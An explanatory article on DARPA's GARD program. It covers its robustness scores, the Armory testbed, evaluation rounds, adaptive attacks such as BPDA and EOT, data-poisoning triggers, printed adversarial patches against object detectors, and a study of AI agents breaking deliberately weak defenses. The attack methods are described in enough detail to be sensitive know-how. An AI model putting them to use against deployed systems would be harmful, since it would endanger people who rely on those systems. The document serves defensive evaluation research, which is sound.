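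According to Draper, universities did most of the work on defenses, while companies such as IBM, MITRE and Two Six did most of the testing work. One defense team was at Georgia Tech, where Chau's group had built ShapeShifter in 2018. This attack made object detectors, which find and label the things in a picture, miss stop signs. With GARD's money, the team set out to build defenses that made common-sense checks, such as whether people in a scene were floating in the air, whether an object vanished between video frames, and whether the parts of an object belonged together.

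### Two scores

DARPA built its two main scores from four measurements of a system's accuracy:

- *N* is accuracy with no attack and no defense.
- *P* is accuracy under attack with no defense.
- *M* is accuracy under attack with the new defense.
- *B* is accuracy under attack with a baseline defense, which the testbed team would supply.

The first score, the Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM), is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defense wins back:

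$$\text{DFOM} = \frac{M-P}{N-P}$$

A defense that undoes all the damage gets 1, and a useless one gets 0. The second score, Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD), compares what the new defense wins back with what the baseline wins back:

$$\text{DIBD} = \frac{M-P}{B-P}$$

A defense with a DIBD above 1 beats the baseline. Suppose a system classifies 90% of images correctly without an attack and 10% under attack, and the baseline defense raises accuracy under attack to 40%. A new defense that raises it to 60% recovers 50 of the 80 points lost to the attack, so its DFOM is 50/80, or 0.63. The baseline recovers 30 points, so the new defense's DIBD is 50/30, or 1.67.

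*Beware the Black-Box* (2020), an academic study of recent defenses, also used *M* − *P*, the numerator of both fractions. The gain a defense needed to count as effective depended on how much damage the attack had done. If an attack left an undefended network with 40% accuracy, a defense had to add at least 25 percentage points.

DARPA used a ratio because, it warned, people could game the simple gap between *N* and *M* by using a weak attack. If an attack lowers accuracy only from 90% to 88% and a worthless defense leaves it there, the two-point gap makes the defense look good, but the DFOM is zero.

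The goals rose steeply, and defenses had to exceed each figure.

| Phase | Images: DFOM / DIBD | Sound and video: DFOM / DIBD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 / 1.3 | 0.3 / 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.7 / 2 | 0.7 / 10 |
| 3 | 0.95 / 3 | 0.95 / 100 |

The DIBD equals the new defense's DFOM divided by the baseline's DFOM. A defense can't recover much more than the whole loss, so a DIBD above 3 is possible only if the baseline recovers less than about a third of it, and a DIBD above 100 only if the baseline recovers less than 1%. DARPA probably expected baselines that weak for audio, since it wrote that the literature contained no physical attacks on audio systems and no defenses against them.

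For images, DARPA's example of a baseline was Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 that defense scored 45.8% against twenty steps of PGD, while an ordinary network scores about 95% on clean images and zero under attack. The baseline's DFOM is therefore about 0.48, and the highest DIBD any defense could reach is about 2.1, so even a perfect defense would have failed the Phase 3 goal. The best CIFAR-10 model of 2026 scores 75.28% under attack, which gives it a DFOM of about 0.79 and a DIBD of about 1.6 and meets only one of the two Phase 2 goals. These figures are rough because they come from different networks and attacks, and DARPA wanted larger images than CIFAR-10's. Still, a DIBD goal makes sense only for a particular baseline, and DARPA set the goals before anyone had chosen the baselines.

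A defense's DIBD depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Armory, the testbed that GARD's contractors built, used JPEG compression as the baseline defense in one test, where software sorts aerial photographs. Image compression was among the defenses that Athalye and colleagues had reduced to zero accuracy in 2018. The same new defense will get a much higher DIBD against that baseline than against adversarial training.

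Because scores vary with the images a tester picks, DARPA also asked for histograms of the results and wrote that the targets "must be in the 90th percentile" of values from random samples. The wording is ambiguous. If a defense gets a DFOM of 0.35 on one sample and 0.1 on nine others, a literal reading could mean that it passes Phase 1, because its best tenth of results is above the 0.3 target. DARPA more likely meant that nine samples in ten had to meet the target, in which case the defense fails.

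DARPA also said it would weigh the goals against computing time, energy use, the errors of attack detectors and how much access the attack needed, so the goals were not strictly pass or fail. A defense could exceed its goal and still take too much computing time or energy to be practical.

### The scores on satellite images

Armory's *xView Object Detection Baseline Evaluation*, updated in July 2021, gives real values for three of the four quantities. The software under test detects objects in xView, a collection of satellite photographs. The attacker may change only the pixels inside a square patch, using either masked PGD (PGD confined to the patch) or Robust DPatch.

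The call uses accuracy, but this evaluation reports mean average precision (mAP), the usual score for object detectors. The score is higher when a detector finds more objects and lower when it reports false ones, and it is averaged over the object categories. The formulas work the same way with mAP, but a rise of 0.01 does not mean that the detector gets one more object in a hundred right. With no attack and no defense, the mAP here is 0.284, which is *N* in every row.

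| Attack and patch size in pixels | *P* (undefended) | *B* (baseline defense) | Baseline's DFOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked PGD, 50×50 | 0.142 | 0.139 | −0.02 |
| Masked PGD, 75×75 | 0.071 | 0.094 | 0.11 |
| Masked PGD, 100×100 | 0.076 | 0.092 | 0.08 |
| Robust DPatch, 50×50 | 0.193 | 0.184 | −0.10 |
| Robust DPatch, 75×75 | 0.184 | 0.146 | −0.38 |
| Robust DPatch, 100×100 | 0.173 | 0.165 | −0.07 |

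Masked PGD with the 100×100 patch lowers the detector's score by 0.208, and the baseline recovers 0.016 of that, a DFOM of about 0.08. A hypothetical new defense that scored 0.100 under the same attack would recover 0.024. Its DIBD would be 0.024/0.016, or 1.5, above the Phase 1 goal of 1.3, but its DFOM would be only 0.12, well short of 0.3. The detector would still be nearly useless, and the DIBD would be high because the baseline was so poor. To reach a DFOM of 0.3, the defense would need a score of about 0.138.

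Such a small denominator also makes the DIBD sensitive to small errors in the baseline's score, which are likely because the test set had only 100 images. If the baseline's true score were 0.097 instead of 0.092, the hypothetical defense would have a DIBD of 1.1 and fail Phase 1. If the true score were 0.087, the DIBD would be 2.2 and the defense would meet the Phase 2 goal.

With the 50×50 patch, the DIBD is meaningless because the baseline does slightly worse than no defense, which makes *B* − *P* equal to −0.003. A good defense that raised the score to 0.200 would get a DIBD of −19, while a harmful one that lowered it to 0.130 would get +4, which beats the Phase 3 goal. The same problem occurs in all three Robust DPatch rows, so it affects four of these six tests. The DFOM avoids it here because the attack always lowers the score substantially, which keeps *N* − *P* well above zero.

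Neither score counts the performance a defense loses when nobody is attacking. The baseline lowers the detector's score on clean images from 0.284 to 0.232, a loss more than three times as large as the 0.016 it recovers under the largest masked PGD patch. If mAP averaged across images as accuracy does, which is only roughly true, the baseline would raise the overall score only when attackers had put that patch in more than three quarters of the images. DARPA did not list this loss among its further measures, but Armory's developers did report it. In the podcast, Draper treated the tradeoff as central, saying that policymakers need to know how much accuracy they are giving up and how much robustness they are getting in return.

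### The rule on published attacks

All these scores depend on the attack used. *M* is only an upper bound, like any accuracy measured under attack, so the DFOM is one too. DARPA nevertheless wrote that "GARD will rely exclusively on published attacks," and it put the development of novel attacks by performers out of scope. If there were too few published attacks to support the research, the government would renegotiate the work.

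The testbed team had slightly more freedom. It had to add new attacks as other researchers published them, "adapting them as necessary to the Evaluation Scenarios." DARPA's examples were moving an attack into the physical world and running it under black-box conditions. These changes affect the attacker's surroundings and access but don't make the attack adaptive.

DARPA gave no reason for the rule in the call, but there is a decent case for it. About thirteen teams were going to submit defenses, and a common set of attacks would make their scores comparable and stop any team from testing its defense with a weak attack of its own. Armory's builders took comparability seriously, and Armory describes evaluations in which testers can swap attacks or defenses because they all share a standard software interface. The rule also kept the program focused on defense. DARPA believed that attackers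 were already winning, and money spent on inventing attacks would not have gone to defenses.

Two defenses can face the same attack without facing an equally hard test. Thermometer encoding, which Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018, shows how this can distort the scores. Adversarial training alone, the baseline here, scores about 50%, and an undefended network scores zero. The defense's creators reported 80% for thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training, which would have been a DIBD of 80/50, or 1.6. Even their most damaging result, from a transfer attack, would have given 1.34, just over the Phase 1 goal. The adaptive attack that broke the defense lowered the DIBD to 0.6. By the call's measure, a defense that made an adversarially trained network less robust would have counted as progress until someone built an attack for it.

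Whether the rule forbids this depends on what "novel" means. BPDA and EOT, the methods that broke most of the 2018 defenses, were published a year before the call, so using them against a new defense could count as using a published attack. So could many of the changes that Tramèr and colleagues made to attacks in 2020, such as taking larger steps, running for longer or averaging over a defense's randomness. Other changes are harder to count as published attacks. For example, targeting one wrong category and its detector at a time meant designing a new objective for one defense, which a strict reader of the call would have ruled out for a performer.

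A looser reading still leaves unclear who was supposed to mount adaptive attacks. The Government Evaluator wrote scenarios, and the testbed team supplied a reference attack for each one. The defense teams came closest to having that duty, because DARPA told them to identify the "breaking points" of their own algorithms. They knew their defenses best but had the least to gain from breaking them. At least one team had the skill, since Chau's group had built ShapeShifter, and Chau told Georgia Tech that the way to develop the best defenses was to study how an attacker thinks.

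The program seems to have applied the rule loosely. Armory's description of its speaker-identification test, which it dates to June 2020, six months after the planned start, includes adaptive attacks in the threat model. Google Research contributed a set of deliberately broken defenses so that researchers could practice finding the faults in them.

Tramèr and colleagues acknowledged a contract under Mądry's name, HR001120C0015. Armory lists a DARPA contract of the same series and fiscal year, HR001120C0114, and MIT, where Mądry worked, is on the second-hand list of GARD teams. This makes it more likely, though not certain, that GARD helped pay for their study.

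Draper told Federal News Network that the new algorithms were meant to stop "known attacks," while the theory would deal with attacks that nobody had thought of yet. On this view the published-attacks rule is reasonable, because it applies only to the algorithms. But it leaves the program heavily dependent on the theory for protection against future attacks. In the podcast, about a year before GARD ended, Draper said that practice was still ahead of theory and that the field had no measure of security comparable to the length of an encryption key. Without that theory, protection against unknown attacks depended entirely on the testers' skill.

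DARPA later paid for attackers directly. Its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes a program that will combine selected performers into an "AI red team," a group that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. DARPA encouraged applicants to bring in specialists in physical security, computer vision and robotics so that the attacks would be varied. SABER deals with battlefield systems, which GARD deliberately excluded, so the decision to fund attackers may reflect a different purpose more than a lesson learned.

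## Armory and the program's evaluation rounds

Two Six Technologies, a defense contractor, built GARD's testbed, Armory. In the Open Source Initiative podcast, Draper described it as a tool for people who test the AI systems their organization builds or buys. Armory settled much of what the call for proposals had left open, including which tasks the defenses had to protect, which attacks they faced and how much their developers could see in advance.

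### From configuration file to score

An Armory test starts with a configuration file, a short text file that specifies the scenario, the dataset, the model, the attack and its settings, the defense, the scores to compute and the container. A container is a software package that includes the exact version of every library a program depends on, so the program runs the same way on any suitable computer.

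Armory checks the configuration file's format and starts the container. If the defense sits in a performer's own code repository, even a private one, Armory downloads it. The scenario, a program written for one kind of task, then loads the model and the data. It runs the model on the unaltered inputs, runs the attack, and runs the model again on the altered inputs. It writes the scores to a file and, on request, saves the attacked pictures, videos or sounds so that a person can check them. To compare two defenses, a tester changes only the defense entry in the configuration file.

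The container solves a problem that had badly slowed academic testers, who often could not run published defense code. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gathered 211 papers that proposed distinct defenses and had public code. After a few hours' work on each, they could run the code from only 46. Most of the others depended on outdated libraries or lacked instructions.

### Tracking pedestrians in a simulated street

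In one scenario, dated October 2022 in a later version of Armory's *Scenarios*, software has to follow several pedestrians through videos of a city simulated in CARLA, a free driving simulator. Every frame contains a green screen, which the attacker fills with a pattern. The dataset records the lighting in each scene, so Armory can draw the pattern as if someone had printed it and put it up in the street. The pattern has to stay the same throughout the video, though its apparent size and angle may change as the camera moves. The attacker may put any pattern inside the green screen but may change nothing outside it, so the perturbation budget is an area.

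The model under test combines Faster R-CNN, a common object detector, with ByteTrack, which links the people detected in one frame to those in the next. Three scores measure the result. Detection accuracy (DetA) measures how well the detected people match the real ones, and association accuracy (AssA) measures how well the tracker keeps hold of each person over time. The third, HOTA, combines them:

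$$\text{HOTA} = \sqrt{\text{DetA}\times\text{AssA}}$$

Armory averages this over several standards for how closely a predicted box must fit the real person.

Armory runs two attacks here, both adapted from published ones. In the Adversarial Patch attack, the operation that draws the pattern into the scene is differentiable, so the attack can follow the gradient from the tracker's error back to the pattern. It takes 100 steps. The drawing operation in the Robust DPatch attack is not differentiable, and that attack takes 1,000 smaller steps and is considerably slower. Armory's *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations* gives the scores on 20 development videos, with JPEG compression of each frame as the baseline defense.

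| Defense | Attack | DetA | AssA | HOTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| None | Robust DPatch | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| None | Adversarial Patch | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| JPEG | None | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| JPEG | Robust DPatch | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| JPEG | Adversarial Patch | no result | no result | no result |

Both attacks work mainly by spoiling detection. The tracker still follows fairly well the people it has found.

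JPEG compression lowers the tracker's score more than the Robust DPatch attack does. The tracker scores 0.42 with compression and no attack, and 0.48 under attack without compression. With *N* = 0.55, *P* = 0.48 and *M* = 0.34, the baseline's DFOM is −0.14/0.07, or −2. A performer's DIBD against this baseline would be meaningless, as it was for most of the satellite-image tests.

An older CARLA scenario, with one pedestrian and a different tracker, gave similar results. An early 2022 version of Armory's *Scenarios* scores the tracker by how much its predicted box overlaps the real one, with 1 for a perfect match. The attack cut the score from 0.59 to 0.18. The video compression defense lowered the score on clean video to 0.50 and left the score under attack at 0.18, for a DFOM of zero.

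### Eight rounds

Two Six published notes with each new version of Armory, and Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of armory-testbed* collects them. Several versions are labeled with the number of an evaluation round, up to "Eval 8" in October 2023. Eight rounds in the program's planned 48 months is one every six months, which fits the twice-yearly reviews in DARPA's call. No version is labeled for the second or fourth round, so the table places those rounds by date.

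| Round | Armory version | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 to 0.11, 2020 | Sorting aerial photographs, identifying speakers, recognizing actions in video, traffic-sign software trained on poisoned data |
| 2 (inferred) | 0.12, late 2020 | Finding objects in satellite images and in photographs of printed patches, transcribing speech, combining radar with optical images |
| 3 | 0.13, 2021 | Green screens in real photographs, speech with an echo, patches at random positions |
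| 4 (inferred) | 0.14, 2021 to early 2022 | CARLA: detecting objects with color and depth cameras, tracking one pedestrian |
| 5 | 0.15, 2022 | Attacks that also alter depth readings, a second kind of poisoning, new scores for speech and for bias |
| 6 | 0.16, from October 2022 | Tracking several pedestrians, views from overhead, poisoned audio |
| 7 | 0.17 and 0.18, 2023 | Poisoned object detectors, new overhead scenes |
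| 8 | 0.19, October 2023 | A general-purpose patch attack, updates to the detector-poisoning test |

The tasks roughly followed the call's plan to move from single sensors to combinations. Most of the attacks came from academic papers, as the call's rule on published attacks required, and Two Six and its partners adapted them. Their CARLA version of Robust DPatch, for example, corrected the pattern's colors for the lighting in the scene, and from the fifth round could also change the depth readings.

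Some of the new scores detected failures that a plain error rate misses. Speech software is usually judged by its word error rate, the number of wrong, missing or extra words divided by the number of words spoken. An attacker who turns "the bridge is safe to cross today" into "the bridge is not safe to cross today" reverses the meaning, but the word error rate is only 14% because the attack adds one word to seven. In the fifth round, Armory began to measure whether the transcript contradicted the original sentence.

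The same round added scores for the side effects of defenses against poisoning. A common defense filters suspicious items out of the training data. Armory checks whether the filter also removes harmless items from only a few categories, which would make the model worse at those categories. The round also added a better baseline than JPEG compression, a "perfect filter" that removes exactly the poisoned items. No real defense can identify exactly those items, but the result shows the most damage that filtering could repair.

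The last round seems to have added little. Apart from the patch attack, the notes for version 0.19 mainly list extra baselines for the seventh round, updated libraries and small fixes. The evaluators may have reused the earlier scenarios with stronger attacks, or they may have been winding the work down.

### What the developers could not see

The data was the most clearly held-out part of Armory's evaluations. For each new CARLA task, and for the earlier green-screen photographs, Two Six released a development set first and a separate test set one or more versions later.

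| Task | Development data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Green screens in real photographs | 0.13.0 | 0.13.2 |
| First CARLA detection and tracking sets | 0.14.0 | 0.14.2 |
| Revised CARLA detection and tracking sets | 0.15.0 | 0.15.4 |
| Tracking several pedestrians, overhead detection | 0.16.0 | 0.16.2 |
| New overhead detection scenes | 0.17.1 | 0.18.1 |

Two Six also released new triggers late for some poisoning tests. A trigger is a small mark or sound that an attacker hides in the training data so that the model will misbehave when the trigger appears again. A defense that had only learned to spot the triggers used in development would probably have missed the new ones.

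This was a true held-out test only if performers had to hand in their defenses before the test data came out. A note from late 2020 mentions model weights that users "submitted" as compressed files, which suggests some kind of handover, but the notes contain no deadlines.

In Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations*, an Adversarial Patch attack lowered an undefended street-level detector's mAP nearly twice as much on the test images, which nobody had been able to tune for, as on the development images. With the same settings, the attack lowered mAP from 0.76 to 0.54 on the development images and from 0.79 to 0.38 on the test images. Part of the gap may be chance, since there were 31 development images and 20 test images. On the test images, the attack raised the number of phantom objects the detector reported from about 4 per image to more than 42, and the share of real objects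 it missed from 16% to 40%.

The detector that used both color and depth had a defended version, probably the "robust fusion" network that Two Six had added as a baseline. Its DFOM, worked out from Armory's mAP scores, varies widely:

| Data | Robust DPatch | Adversarial Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Test | 0.89 | 0.18 |

Based on the development results, this defense should have undone about half the damage from the Adversarial Patch attack, but on the test images it undid less than a fifth, which would have missed the Phase 1 goal of 0.3. Against Robust DPatch it undid 0.89 of the damage, which would have beaten the Phase 2 goal of 0.7. The 0.89 is unreliable because Robust DPatch lowered the undefended detector's score by only 0.09, so rounding alone could move the result by a tenth or more.

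In 2020, Armory's developers wrote that evaluators would perform black-box, white-box and adaptive attacks on defenses in the aerial-photograph and poisoned-traffic-sign scenarios. For the black-box attacks, they promised to use "a held-back model or dataset" as the substitute on which to build the attack images. That would have been a real test of transfer, because defenders cannot tune against a substitute they cannot see. The speaker-identification scenario was weaker because performers received both of its baseline models, each of which served as the substitute for the other.

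In most entries from 2021 and January 2022, adaptive attacks are the only kind promised. By October 2022 those promises were gone, and a few entries just listed black-box, white-box and adaptive attacks as types that a scenario covered. The evaluators may still have been running adaptive attacks. DARPA had released Armory to the public by then, and outsiders had no use for a description of what evaluators would do to performers. In late 2020 Two Six had added a way for testers to override parts of a model during an adaptive attack, so someone intended to run such attacks.

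In Armory's early baseline results on aerial photographs, the undefended model was right 93% of the time on clean images and 6% of the time when an attacker added the same disturbance to every image. With JPEG compression, accuracy under attack rose to 40%, but Armory's developers had used a transfer attack, making the attack images against the undefended model and then testing them on the defended one. These results give JPEG compression a DFOM of 0.39, above the Phase 1 goal, even though Athalye and colleagues had reduced the accuracy of models defended by image compression to zero two years earlier.

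An overstated baseline also distorts the score of every defense compared with it. Suppose a performer's defense got 50% right under a proper adaptive attack. Against a baseline of 40%, its DIBD would be 44/34, or 1.29, just short of the Phase 1 goal of 1.3. If an adaptive attack had cut the JPEG baseline to 10%, the same defense's DIBD would have been 44/4, or 11.

The video results from July 2021 contain a similar warning sign. One attack, which makes faint changes to the most important frames, cut the undefended model's accuracy from 92% to zero, and plain video compression restored it to 81%. Compression restored no accuracy against patches that cover a tenth of the picture. When such a simple defense undoes nearly all of a faint attack's effect, the attack most likely did not take the defense into account.

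Armory's result pages cover only baseline models and baseline defenses, not the performers' defenses. The release notes, which run from early 2020 until after the eighth round, mention performers mainly in instructions about which version to install. These records don't show whether any team met DARPA's goals, whether scores rose from round to round, or whether a defense that did well in one round failed against an adaptive attack in the next. Individual teams may have published their own results, but those could not show how their defenses fared against the Government Evaluator's attacks. GARD separated the people who built defenses from the people who tested them in order to make that comparison.

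### The missing result for JPEG compression

The pedestrian-tracking table has an empty row for JPEG compression under the Adversarial Patch attack. Armory's developers explain that the compression "is not implemented in PyTorch and so is not fully differentiable." PyTorch, the software library in which they built the tracker, records every calculation so that it can work backward and find gradients. When a frame leaves PyTorch for another program to compress it, the record stops and the attack cannot get the gradients it needs. The object-detection results, both street-level and overhead, have the same gap for the same reason.

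Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, introduced in 2018 to handle missing gradients, applies here. The attacker compresses each frame with the real JPEG program, then ignores the compression when working backward from the tracker's error to the pattern. The method had already beaten image compression, and it takes a few lines of code. The approximation gets worse as the compression gets heavier, so the attack might have needed extra steps.

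Even with the compression rewritten in PyTorch, an attacker would still have needed to approximate the gradient. JPEG saves space by rounding, and rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, as in the toy classifier that rounded its pixels.

The missing result for JPEG compression matters because Adversarial Patch is the stronger attack. In Armory's results on the overhead development images, the undefended detector has an mAP of 0.65 without an attack, 0.43 under Robust DPatch and 0.05 under Adversarial Patch. With JPEG compression, the detector scores 0.40 under Robust DPatch, slightly below the undefended detector's 0.43. Comparing that 0.40 with the undefended 0.05 under Adversarial Patch could wrongly suggest that compression helped.

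The same problem had occurred in July 2021, when one of the attacks on speech transcription had no result against the baseline defense, MP3 compression, because the two were incompatible. A few missing results are forgivable for baselines. But a performer's defense with a step outside PyTorch would also have gone untested against the stronger patch attack unless someone adapted the attack to it. Shattered gradients had misled academic testers in this way in 2018, and Armory's public records do not make clear whether anyone in GARD adapted the attack.

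### Learning to attack

Two Six's staff knew about the remedy in some form. Armory's tutorial on adaptive attacks has three lessons, "Developing a Custom Attack," "Patch a Gradient Function" and "Develop a Proxy Model." The second title describes the remedy the JPEG case needed, replacing a missing or useless gradient with one the attacker supplies. A proxy model imitates the target closely enough for an attacker to use the proxy's gradients. Two Six moved the tutorial into Armory's main code in version 0.16.0, shortly before it published the tracking results with the empty row. The most likely explanation for the gap is therefore that baselines had low priority.

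The tutorial uses simple examples to show how to set up an attack in Armory. It is not meant to teach strong attacks, and refers readers to the 2020 study by Tramèr and colleagues for those.

For practice, GARD offered the *Self-study course in evaluating adversarial robustness*, a set of deliberately weak defenses from Google Research. Nicholas Carlini and Alexey Kurakin, who also co-wrote the 2019 guide to evaluation, made it in 2020. Learners try to break the defenses, which DARPA called "test dummies." Each one uses an idea that real defenses have used.

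Carlini, Rando and colleagues later used 24 of these exercises to test whether AI agents could break defenses by themselves. They gave the agents four steps, which they took from the way human experts work:

1. Write a function that runs the defended model on an input, and check that it gives the right answers.
2. Make that function differentiable.
3. Try an attack with a single step, to see whether the gradient points anywhere useful.
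4. Extend it to an attack with many steps, such as PGD.

The toy classifier that rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 5 can serve as an exercise. In step 1, the learner runs it on the original image, (100, 150, 200), and gets a score of 18, "cat." In step 2, the learner finds that the rounding makes the gradient zero, and so ignores the rounding on the backward pass. In step 3, the learner changes each pixel by the full budget of 8 at once, which gives (108, 142, 192). The classifier rounds this to (110, 140, 190), which scores −22, "dog." Step 4 would only be needed for a harder model.

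Step 3 is useful when step 2 has gone wrong. Carlini and colleagues describe an agent that met an operation it could not differentiate and made up a gradient, the sum of the input pixels. This gradient looks like a fix because it isn't zero, but it pushes every pixel in the same direction. In the toy example it leads to (108, 158, 208), which rounds to (110, 160, 210) and scores 38. The classifier is now more confident in the label "cat" than before. Someone who skipped the check and went straight to PGD would have recorded a failed attack and perhaps concluded that the defense was robust.

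In exercise 12 of the Google set, the measured robustness depends heavily on the attacker. The defended model classifies 91.4% of clean images correctly. Four agents succeeded in attacking the same defense, reducing the model's accuracy to 45.9%, 6.3%, 5.2% and 2.0%. A tester who had stopped with the first result would have greatly overestimated the defense. Four of the 24 exercises withstood every agent, although their makers knew how to break them.

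The exercises are much easier to break than real defenses. The agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 exercises, where breaking means cutting accuracy to less than half its clean value, but only about 13% of the 51 defenses that came with their original research code. The agent built on the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13 exercises and 11 real defenses. Today's agents are far more capable than these two. The difference between the two sets still reflects the course's design, because the exercises teach the ideas without the tangled code where these agents most often got stuck. The best agent could get only 31 of the 51 real defenses to run as a simple function and only 22 to supply gradients. Armory's containers and common interface dealt with part of that difficulty, so the two GARD tools complemented each other well.

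### DARPA's claim about existing tests

DARPA released Armory in December 2021, along with the self-study course and the program's other tools. In the announcement, DARPA wrote that there were few methods for testing defenses and that existing ones "lack rigor and sophistication."

That was wrong for small changes to images. By then researchers had the rule on adaptive attacks, the 2019 guide with its checks for hidden gradients, and worked examples of 13 broken defenses. They also had shared code. The *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* had argued for it in 2018 because, if each group writes its own attacks, a good score may mean either a robust model or a badly written attack. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, had set up a standardized benchmark for comparing defenses. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the attack library Armory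 relies on, began outside GARD, according to DARPA's own announcement.

DARPA's argument was stronger on how defenses were tested in practice. Croce and colleagues themselves warned that evaluations were often faulty and overstated robustness, and most of the flawed tests that Tramèr's team examined had come from researchers who were trying to follow the rules. The academic standard also covered a narrow range of tasks, and there was no agreed way to test a defense for a pedestrian tracker with a patch in the scene, or for a classifier that combines radar and optical images. The Pentagon's office for operational testing listed the tools in May 2022, with a description of DARPA's project that repeated a milder complaint from the call for proposals, that current tests often use simplistic measures. Armory addresses that complaint fairly well with its rendered patches, its contradiction score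 for speech and its checks on what a filter removes.

Armory does less for rigor. It let testers run adaptive attacks and pointed them to instructions, but the method came from academic papers, and the baseline results that Two Six published often fall short of it. For example, the 40% figure for JPEG compression on aerial photographs came from a test that did not attack the defense itself.

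## Patch attacks on object detectors

The academic tests described so far mostly let an attacker change every pixel slightly, whereas a patch attacker can put any pattern in the scene but only in one region. Patches are practical in the physical world because the attacker only has to print one and leave it where a camera will see it. They usually target object detectors. GARD's tests of patch attacks differed more from usual academic practice than its other tests did, and outside researchers have since retested one of the defenses it funded.

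### Sixty printed patches

In the summer of 2019, MITRE gave printed patches to 20 volunteers, who each photographed them with their phones in at least five public places. The volunteers varied the distance, angle and lighting, and about a quarter of the photographs show a patch that isn't lying flat. *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty et al., 2019) describes the resulting dataset of 1,011 photographs. Earlier researchers had mostly tested physical attacks on a computer or in lab-like conditions, according to MITRE's APRICOT web page.

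The patches make a detector report an object that isn't there. Braunegg and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that mistakes a patch on the road for another car and brakes or swerves unnecessarily. To make the patches, they adapted ShapeShifter, the stop-sign attack from Polo Chau's group. They dropped the stop-sign shape and used Expectation over Transformation, averaging the attack over random backgrounds, rotations and sizes so the pattern would work from many viewpoints.

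The team made 60 patches, a circle and a square for each combination of ten object categories, such as apple, cat and suitcase, and three detectors (Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet). All three detectors were trained on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with labeled objects. The printed patches are ten inches across.

Braunegg and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the detector reported an object that overlapped the patch, with confidence above 0.30. For a targeted success, the detector also had to report the category the patch was designed for. They first pasted the patches digitally into COCO images, then ran the detectors on the volunteers' photographs. The table covers only patches tested on the detector they were made for.

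| Detector | Targeted, digital | Targeted, photographed | Any false object, digital | Any false object, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

Patches lost most of their targeted power when they were printed and photographed. Part of the reason is that the volunteers usually stood far from the camera, so a typical patch filled about 2% of the picture. The Faster R-CNN patches succeeded in 15% of the 333 photographs where they filled less than a tenth of the frame, and in all nine where they filled between a tenth and a fifth. Nine photographs are too few for a reliable rate, but the digital tests showed the same trend. An attacker who can get a patch close to the camera should therefore expect a higher success rate than the averages.

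Braunegg and colleagues also trained a detector to find the patches themselves, using synthetic images with patches pasted in. It reached an average precision of 0.943 on the photographs. A detector trained on patches of random noise did almost as well, at 0.936, which suggests that both had mainly learned to look for colorful, busy shapes. The team warned that an attacker with full access to such a detector could probably evade it, perhaps using a patch with more natural colors and textures.

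APRICOT seems to have begun outside GARD. Volunteers took its photographs months before the program's planned start, and GARD isn't listed in the paper's acknowledgments. But DARPA released the dataset as a GARD resource in 2021.

### From photographs to green screens

Testers cannot use APRICOT to run an adaptive attack, because MITRE designed its patches against three undefended detectors and the patterns were fixed once printed. Any defense tested on the photographs therefore faces only a transfer attack, with patches designed without knowledge of that defense. To run an adaptive attack on a new defense, a tester would have to compute new patches, print them and send the volunteers out again to photograph them.

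The Dynamic APRICOT dataset, or DAPRICOT, lets researchers test patches without printing them. Its photographs show a green screen where the patch would be and come with a record of the lighting, so Armory can draw in any pattern, as it does in its simulated streets. The dataset has 15 scenes, each with three screen shapes at three distances, three heights and three camera angles, for a total of 1,215 combinations. In its 2021 announcement, DARPA wrote that APRICOT lets users "project things in 3D." That description fits DAPRICOT much better than the original photographs, so DARPA was probably describing the two together.

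On 100 DAPRICOT images, masked PGD made the detector report the object the attacker wanted 99% of the time, both with and without JPEG compression as a defense, according to Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation*. The other attack, Robust DPatch, succeeded 56% of the time without the defense and 61% with it, so compression may have helped the attacker a little.

These rates are not directly comparable with the 17% success rate of APRICOT's best patches. MITRE's patches had to work in places their designers had never seen, and they lost detail when printed. The DAPRICOT attacker works on scenes already photographed and prints nothing. A real attacker's success rate would probably fall between the two. The stronger attacker is more useful for testing a defense, because any real protection would visibly lower a 99% success rate. When only 17% of attacks succeed, a defense has few to stop, and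 a difference between two defenses can easily be due to chance.

### A certified defense for image classifiers

Academic groups that acknowledge GARD funding developed several defenses against patches. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) begins by attacking two older defenses. Local Gradient Smoothing, by Muzammal Naseer and colleagues, dims the parts of an image where neighboring pixels differ sharply, as they do inside most patches. Digital Watermarking, by Jamie Hayes, masks regions that have an unusually strong influence on the classifier's output. Both seemed to work on ImageNet photographs until the attack took the defense into account.

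| Defense | Patch size in pixels | Accuracy, attack ignores the defense | Accuracy, attack includes the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Gradient Smoothing | 42×42 | 78% | 14% |
| Local Gradient Smoothing | 60×60 | 71% | 3% |
| Digital Watermarking | 42×42 | 56% | 13% |
| Digital Watermarking | 60×60 | 45% | 5% |

In these tests, even an attacker who could place patches only in the corners of the image defeated the smoothing defense of Naseer and colleagues. They had written that it withstood Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Chiang and colleagues didn't need BPDA to attack it because they could compute gradients directly through the smoothing.

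They then built a defense with a proof. Their method, interval bound propagation, replaces each pixel with the range of values it could take. A pixel under the patch could be anything from black to white, and a pixel outside it keeps its one true value. The method then works out the range that each later number in the network could take. For one layer with weights *W* and constant *b*, the bounds on its output are

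$$W\,\frac{\overline{z}+\underline{z}}{2}+b\;\pm\;|W|\,\frac{\overline{z}-\underline{z}}{2}$$

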